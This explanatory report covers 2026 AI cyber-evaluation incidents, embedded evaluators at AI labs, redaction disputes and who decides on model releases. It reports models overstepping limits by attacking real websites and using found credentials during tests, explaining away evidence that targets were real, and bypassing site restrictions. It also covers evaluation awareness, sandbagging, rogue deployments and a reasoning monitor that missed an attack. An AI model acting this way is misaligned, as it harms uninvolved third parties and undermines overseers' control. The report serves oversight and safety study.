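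AISI had also mistakenly made the task harder in a number of runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because they also did so in some runs with the correct instructions.

### Irregular's accidental connection

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude gained access to a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, all using environments from Irregular.

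The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The environment did have access, and Irregular ran it, so Anthropic had described a network it didn't control. Both companies describe a misunderstanding, but neither explains what they had told each other. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and agree on it with the customer, which suggests that earlier agreements were too vague.

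The false statement in the prompt made things worse by giving Claude a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise. In one test, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real web domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the firm's engineers normally check such names but missed this site because it was little known. Because new sites appear all the time, Irregular now thinks testers should repeat the check before each run. Registering the domain for each invented company would be more reliable.

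Irregular gives several reasons why the failures were hard to spot. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Fewer than one advanced simulation in 10,000 went wrong, typically after hundreds of steps, and a log of a hacking test looks suspicious throughout. These are good reasons for missing a bad run. Someone who read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts would have had only a 6% chance of picking any of the six bad runs. But these reasons don't justify missing the open connection, because trying to load an outside web page from each environment could have revealed it before the first run.

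Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents arose in three different scenarios. Anthropic's account is more detailed, which suggests it is right. If so, the fault lay in how Irregular set up its networks in general, and fixing one scenario would not have been enough.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during tests. According to OpenAI, the prompt had again ruled out internet access, and a model exploited a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. The model then found and used credentials for that site, OpenAI says. OpenAI also says that this required no sophisticated escape and was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent check, but when several developers use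 the same tester, one configuration error can affect them all.

### What Anthropic's later review added

Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low. It had used an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set in which Claude did. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer reading, which found no other case of similar severity. The search would have been far smaller if whoever ran the network had kept a list of which environments had internet access.

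| | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | Accidental |
| What the prompt said | Which systems were in and out of scope, with no rules for using the internet | No internet access |
| Who found the problem | AISI's security team | Anthropic, by reviewing old transcripts |
| First known incident to discovery | At most about three days | About six months |

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its stated beliefs. It found that the models had explained away good evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It still thought none of the incidents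 would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. At AISI, the alarm came from network traffic, which shows where data went regardless of the agent's reasoning. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that testers keep network records detailed enough to reveal promptly that a run has left its scope. Someone outside the evaluation team should watch those records, as AISI's security team did.

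### Who should check the isolation

Anthropic says either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, monitored the runs live, or read more of the transcripts and network logs. When two organisations can both make a check, each may assume the other has done it, just as two people who share an approval may each check less carefully. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

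That is a sensible position for a developer, because the developer can stop an outside test by refusing requests to its model. But only the tester can close the tester's network, so starting a test could require both to act. The tester would close the connection and record the settings, and the developer would activate the API key only after its own staff had tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. This would take some of Irregular's 48 to 72 hours, though an automated check could be quick.

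The arrangement suits a contractor better than a government institute. A developer with a veto over each of AISI's tests could use it to delay unwelcome findings. AISI also had reasons to limit what developers see. For the joint investigation that followed, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. AISI could instead give the second key to its own security team or to the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that supported its security work after the incident.

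### New rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had resumed them under new practices by 31 August. It asks testers to use an offline sandbox, which they verify before each evaluation, and a prompt that states the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, for example, instead of claiming that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and the claim becomes false. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

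It is uncertain how much an instruction can achieve. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted AISI's most serious run just before the attack, with another AI model producing all the responses from websites and tools. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

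A direct order therefore worked much better than evidence, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for tests that run thousands of times. The rate for a fresh run might well be lower, because the researchers started from a point where the model was about to attack, and they put the order in a summary rather than in the original prompt. Even so, blocking the connection works whether or not the model follows the order.

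AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor runs live, and design tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its remit. It would also confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route. Internet access now has to be justified instead of being the default, though *Incident Report* doesn't say who must accept the justification. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the changes were in place and that most evaluation work could resume. By then, AISI had gone about two months without its riskiest tests, the ones most likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

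OpenAI had announced less by 4 August, when it promised to review its approach to third-party testing. The review was to cover how it identifies high-risk tests, handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and agrees on when a test must stop. It was also to produce clearer rules for reporting incidents, and AISI's case shows why they are needed. AISI's alarm went off on 28 July, but OpenAI did not learn that its model was involved until 3 August. During those six days, AISI had given OpenAI no reason to check whether the same model was misbehaving in someone else's test.

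### Anthropic suspends live internet access

On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude, this time during internal evaluations and everyday use by staff. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, reports that government sites were among those affected during testing.

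*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for all its internal evaluations. Its July halt had covered only hacking tests. Submitting a web form takes no hacking, so a classifier trained to block cyberattacks might not flag it, and an evaluator might not think of a browsing test as dangerous. A complete ban removes the need to guess which tests are risky. But it also cuts off tests that used the internet harmlessly, and it doesn't address a model's actions during everyday use.

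### What a test loses without the internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it is less realistic. If an offline test underestimates a model, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. This is a serious objection to offline testing, but neither Irregular nor AISI gives scores for the same model with and without a connection, so the size of the effect is unknown. Access can also push scores too high, for example if a model finds a published solution. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol could have completed its task at AISI without the out-of-scope actions it took.

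The best substitute for internet access depends on why the test needs it. AISI provided access mainly so that agents could download tools. Testers can install common tools in advance or allow downloads from a short list of approved sources, though OpenAI's experience with its package store shows that the download service itself needs strict limits. If a model needs to look things up, a stored copy of selected web pages may be enough. The copy will have gaps and go out of date, but the model can't reach real people through it.

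Some tests need websites and people that respond. A second AI model can simulate them, as in AISI's reconstruction. No real person or system can be harmed, and researchers can change one detail at a time. However, this method measures hacking skill less reliably, because the second model may let an attack succeed that would fail against a real system.

Simulation also works badly if the tested model recognises it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic had a similar problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.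 Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real people.

A live connection is hardest to replace when the test measures how a model deals with real services that change and react to its actions. Anthropic's condition for outside testers, that someone can reliably detect and halt a run that goes wrong, is a reasonable minimum for such tests. The evaluator shouldn't decide whether a test meets it, because she gets the more realistic result while the risk falls on people who don't know about the test.

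## Evaluators who work inside a lab with employee-level access

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works within the developer, with access close to an employee's. She can search internal records herself and question the people who wrote them, whereas other outside testers normally see only what the developer decides to send them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, which had already worked with the company under several narrower arrangements.

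### One researcher for three weeks

In early 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to METR, Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions. He could read about these systems and run agents on them. METR does not mention him having a copy of the model weights or any power over releases, and testing a monitor requires neither.

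Rein found several new flaws, though none seriously undermined Anthropic's main published claims about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One was a bug that was gone within a day of his finding it. He would probably have missed it if he had read only the documentation, which describes how monitoring is meant to work.

Rein's full 26-page report went to Anthropic, while some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. He therefore knew things about Anthropic that he couldn't tell everyone at his own organisation. The restriction made sense because much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents not knowing how it worked. A full list of its weak points would be useful to an intruder or to a misaligned model that came across it.

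### Internal models from four companies

METR published more of Rein's findings in May, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

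Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning traces. Each company also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but "had no editorial control", according to METR (2026).

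This division of powers is sensible because the owner of a secret decides whether to release it and the evaluator decides what to conclude. But any company could leave the study silently before approving its disclosures. If five companies had started and the one with the worst results had left, readers would have seen four reassuring cases without knowing about the fifth. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It admits that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

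METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the breadth and depth of access in the study made it possible to make a statement about the limits of the risk without the caveats METR's earlier projects needed. Only Anthropic's part of the study involved an embedded researcher.

### The team that joined Anthropic in October

METR also began an inquiry, which became public in September, into the incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. Anthropic's staff gathered transcripts for it. METR did not need a copy of the weights or power over releases to read old transcripts, but it depended on the staff to find them, and Anthropic's first search for such incidents had missed some.

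Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The arrangement lets evaluators read that information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

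EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the reported terms, METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories, but it decides what falls within them.

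The comparison with risk teams is more informative than the phrase "employee-level", because employees of the same company have very different permissions. EconoTimes' account of the terms doesn't mention a copy of the weights or any power to release, change or shut down a model, and an employee's access doesn't necessarily include any of these.

### What Anthropic redacted

Two pieces of METR's work from the same autumn show how redaction powers work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They read only Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

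Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

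| Work in 2026 | What METR could see or use | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Rein's three weeks | Some monitoring and security systems | Full report to Anthropic, redacted version to some METR staff |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, reasoning traces and non-public information | Companies approved non-public facts but not the report |
| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact anything |
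| Assessment of research speed | The private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose this |
| Embedded team | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic had no veto but could redact within set categories |

Anthropic left the first review alone even though it could have blocked it, then cut the later one heavily despite having less power over it. The most likely reason is that the earlier reviewers had handled fewer secrets. They had one document, written to explain Anthropic's reasoning, whereas the later team had much of the data behind that document. If so, deeper access may lead to better conclusions but reduce the share of the evidence that evaluators can publish.

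METR disagreed with Anthropic on one point despite redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The private report gave METR grounds for doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, compares the public and private versions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was probably lower, but also considered an overall factor above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Permission to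 read the private report was all the access METR needed to discover this difference.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

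OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include model snapshots, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR can run model snapshots from this training and read transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run.

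Limiting METR's access to one training run follows least privilege more closely than giving it general access, but METR may then be unable to follow a suspicious pattern into another run. OpenAI could reduce this problem by naming someone who can quickly extend access when an evaluator gives a reason.

Apollo Research, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, has agreed to publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This unusual rule keeps office rumours out of published findings, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company. An employee may mention a problem that nobody has written down, and Apollo couldn't report it without OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence.

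OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

### Apollo Research's case for embedding evaluators

Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue an unintended goal. In September 2026, Apollo argued that evaluators have to work within companies to assess this risk properly.

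The argument assumes that serious risks arise before release. Developers use their most capable models internally, often to write code or help with research, and a model may misbehave there months before customers can use it. A test scheduled for the week before launch would come too late to catch this. METR's conclusion that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments supports the assumption.

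Apollo's second premise is that the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Two companies could use identical models and face different risks if only one monitors its agents well. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect reasoning about it. Evaluators cannot settle the first or third claim by testing only the finished model.

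The third premise is that models may recognise tests and behave better during them. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) cites Apollo's research, in which evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Removing that awareness increased covert harmful behaviour. These figures are a year old, but the attempts to reconstruct the 2026 incidents ran into the same problem with newer models.

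Apollo concludes from these premises that evaluators need to observe training, testing and internal use from within the company. It also warns in its principles that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

### How much of an employee's access the argument requires

The first premise mainly concerns timing. If a risk can arise during internal use, an evaluator needs access to the model before or during that use. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had such access at four companies without placing a team in each. But METR tested those models during a single month, and a company that trains continuously may have a quite different model by the next month. A permanent team could notice the change without negotiating a new agreement.

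The second premise supports broad permission to read and search. An evaluator who has to request each document by name must already know that it exists, and every request reveals what she suspects. But read access is not always enough. If a monitor has raised no alerts for a month, the agents may have behaved well or the monitor may be broken. The evaluator can find out whether the monitor works by giving it examples of bad behaviour and checking whether it reacts. She needs permission to run this test, though she can use a separate copy of the monitor.

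Records of real work also help with the third premise, because nobody staged the work as a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from models' reasoning traces. An evaluator can read these traces without changing anything. She can use the kind of remote interface described earlier to alter a model's internal suspicion that it is being tested.

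Apollo's premises therefore justify early access, broad read access and permission to run experiments on separate copies, but not permission to alter live monitors, training runs or public models. Such permission could also spoil the evidence. If an evaluator changed a monitor that later missed an attack, neither she nor the company could be sure whose mistake had caused the failure.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that reproducing a test may require access to the weights, EconoTimes reports. That could be a reason to give evaluators more than employee-level access, but a second team could rerun the test on the developer's machines. It would need its own copy of the weights only if it suspected that the developer had substituted a different model or interfered with the result.

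### More insiders and another target

Every embedded evaluator is one more insider, so the usual limits on employees should apply to METR's team as well.

The added risk depends on which group the evaluators join. If each person has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, adding six people to a group of 200 raises the chance of at least one malicious member from 18.1% to 18.6%. Adding six to a group of 20 raises it from 2.0% to 2.6%, an increase of almost a third. Letting six evaluators read internal documents that 200 people can already read adds little risk. Adding them to a small group that can copy the weights would weaken a much more important restriction, and Apollo's argument doesn't support doing so.

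Intruders may also attack the evaluator's organisation to reach the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May others probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. They failed, and METR believes neither attack exposed sensitive information. It called both near misses and spent more on security.

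Embedding evaluators can reduce this risk. If METR's staff read Anthropic's files on Anthropic's equipment, the company's controls protect the files and METR doesn't need to store them. The benefit disappears if an evaluator copies her notes to METR's systems to write the report. Anthropic could avoid this by having the team draft the report on Anthropic's machines and removing confidential details before the draft leaves.

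### One evaluator, several competitors

METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff could carry know-how from one company to another without meaning to. This risk is greater with embedded evaluators because they see more of a company's methods than other outside testers do.

METR keeps its teams at different companies apart, under the rules in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This becomes harder as more companies take in embedded evaluators. METR lists 27 technical staff, not counting its leaders, and separate teams of six at four companies would leave only three of them to compare the results.

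Apollo Research defends evaluators who work with several developers. Detecting scheming takes different skills from building models and doesn't give a company a competitive advantage, so one organisation can build up the expertise and use it for all the developers. An evaluator can also review sensitive material and report only her conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing anything secret.

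*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also have secrets to protect. An evaluator who works on a company laptop may reveal to the company her test questions and what she has been searching for. She could keep her most sensitive questions off the laptop and use them in a separate test run from outside the company.

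### Whether embedded evaluators can stay independent

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and only has authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. Months of working together in the same office could strengthen such ties.

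METR has some protection against financial pressure. It says that it takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, and that it discloses conflicts of interest it cannot remove. But the companies give it access and a large amount of free model use. Losing these might hurt METR more than losing a donor, because it could no longer do its work.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is harder to defend. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire may do useful work on those terms without providing an independent check.

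In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, offers a good reply to the worry about friendly evaluators. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had investigated well, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. Cotra adds that competitors could copy safety practices that work, and that people who gain less from fast progress could join the debate about standards.

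This conflicts with Apollo's suggestion that an evaluator can report only a conclusion. It also depends on what the company allows. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the kind of question that Cotra wants them to judge themselves. But METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing.

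A better arrangement would let someone other than the company decide disputed redactions. Anthropic may be right that a detail would help its competitors, but it also has an incentive to remove details that would embarrass it. A neutral expert with access to the unredacted report could tell these cases apart. This would add another insider, though that person would need to read only the disputed passages.

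### Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside labs by law

METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for regulators, and a bank cannot send them away after a critical report. METR did not originally present itself as this kind of check, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says it had not intended to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight.

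*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier labs, require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. A legal requirement to embed evaluators would answer part of Gyges's objection, since a company could no longer end all embedded evaluation whenever it liked. But the evaluators would not be independent if the company could still choose them, replace them or decide what they may publish.

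Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Such a law could favour the largest companies, because hosting evaluators and reviewing their reports would cost them relatively little, while a smaller developer might struggle to find the staff. The law could apply only to the most capable models, but a small company that trained one would still face the cost.

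In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei's September essay on different grounds. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but he questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection to companies' control over regulation would be weaker if a public body selected and paid the evaluators and settled disputes over redactions.

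Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

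## Who decides on release, safeguards and shutdown

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million. Leeson ran both the bank's trading on the Singapore futures exchange and the office that recorded and settled those trades. He hid his losses in an error account that he kept out of most reports to London. Head office believed he was making large profits at little risk, so it kept sending him the money the exchange demanded as security.

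According to the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision's *Inquiry into the Circumstances of the Collapse of Barings* (July 1995), the bank's internal auditors pointed out in the summer of 1994 that the trader Nick Leeson could make a trade and then have his own staff record it as he wished. They recommended that he give up several duties, including reconciling the accounts, but he kept them. The auditors accepted that he would stay involved in both trading and settlement, because the settlement office had few experienced people. His hidden losses stood at £208 million at the end of 1994 and roughly quadrupled in the next two months.

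Outside auditors nearly caught Leeson in early 1995, when they asked about some £50 million that seemed to be missing. He gave them forged confirmations, and some of them, which he had faxed from his flat, had "From Nick & Lisa" printed at the top.

Leeson produced the trading results and controlled the records that should have been used to check them, while the London office sent money based on those results. Separating the two roles did not help, because London had only Leeson's figures to go on. A manager who decides on a release from an evaluator's summary is in the same position unless someone else has checked the test. That person has to get the transcripts from the system that stored them, because copies supplied by the evaluator could be falsified, as Leeson's faxes were.

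### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board

At OpenAI, staff put their test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned safeguards into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can ask for more tests or recommend different release conditions, but the chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision. The *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI's leaders decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

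Those leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's decisions. An adviser who objects to several launches in a row might not be reappointed.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) also said that the committee may delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The power to delay is more useful than the power to reverse, because a reversal may come after customers have used the model. But the committee can delay a release only if it hears about a problem before the launch, and under the framework, not every evaluator's objection goes to the committee automatically.

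An individual evaluator can't block a release. She can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation to see whether her finding was included. She can also report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's procedure for raising concerns, but the launch can go ahead during the investigation.

In August, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that at the end of July it had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. This puts each test close to people who know the field, but somebody still has to notice when two moderate risks add up to a serious one,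 and OpenAI's account gives that job to Jain.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. Between those dates, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some of Astra's training and testing met new security requirements while a large share stayed paused. The company's own leaders still had to judge when the safeguards were good enough for work to go on.

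Developers sometimes hold models back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed models including GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company's models now have to pass one safety review before they move from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An evaluator's warning can therefore change a decision at several points, most of them long before launch.

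### Decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. They decided after staff experts had commented on the test report, then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In October 2024 Anthropic had made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan understands the models very well, but as head of science he also has research to deliver, so his approval was less independent than approval from someone with no models to launch.

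Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This addresses one of the weaknesses at Barings, because the people who make the decision can no longer choose on their own who checks the evidence. The new powers do not include a veto over a release. The trust's remaining influence is indirect, through the directors it appoints.

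Anthropic has also changed what happens when safeguards aren't ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. An evaluator who thinks the company is breaking a fixed promise like that can point to the promise itself. Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has relied on risk reports, which can fit an unforeseen situation better, but an evaluator who disagrees with one has to persuade the people who wrote it.

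Google has published less about who decides. Version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, named several councils that could approve the response to a dangerous capability, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Version 3, seven months later, allowed general release only after an "appropriate governance function" had found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The outside reviewer reasonably found the governance section of version 3.1 thin, since readers can't tell from such wording who would have to refuse approval.

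Google is clearer about separating testers from developers. According to its Gemini 2.5 model cards, people outside the development team run some of the tests that inform release decisions. Developers receive the general findings but not the test questions, so they can't train the model to pass them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Subject teams under the head of safety | Internal teams, with some outside testers | Internal teams, some of them outside model development |
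| Who judges the results | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, and outside reviewers of risk reports | Governance councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Governance councils |
| Who can step in | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Board, with the trust able to request outside review | Google's senior management |
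| Can an evaluator block a release alone? | No | No | No |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the features companies' policies share. At these three companies, an evaluator can report that a condition has been met, and someone more senior decides whether to halt.

### Models that staff run before release

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During this internal use, the model may have access to the company's code and training systems, and some staff may use a helpful-only version.

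Companies mostly decide for themselves which staff may run a helpful-only model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to write a plan for managing the risks of internal use and follow it. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company could let every researcher run a helpful-only model and still comply, as long as its plan allowed this and addressed the risk in some way.

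Some companies have introduced or promised reviews of internal model use. Anthropic held a 24-hour review, including checks for sandbagging, before staff could use Mythos Preview. The investigators in the British sandbagging game had far longer and still misjudged most of their models, although automated tests can cover a great deal in a day. Google said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

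In *'We can't trust them completely'*, published in Fortune in October, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank. One of them, Alan Chan, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He called running them with cyber safeguards off "potentially a factor" in some of the year's incidents, but named no particular case. The companies' own reports support part of this, since both OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests behind their July disclosures without some of their public safeguards. The reports don't show that staff outside testing teams could routinely do the same. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also argues that regulation should cover risky uses behind closed doors.

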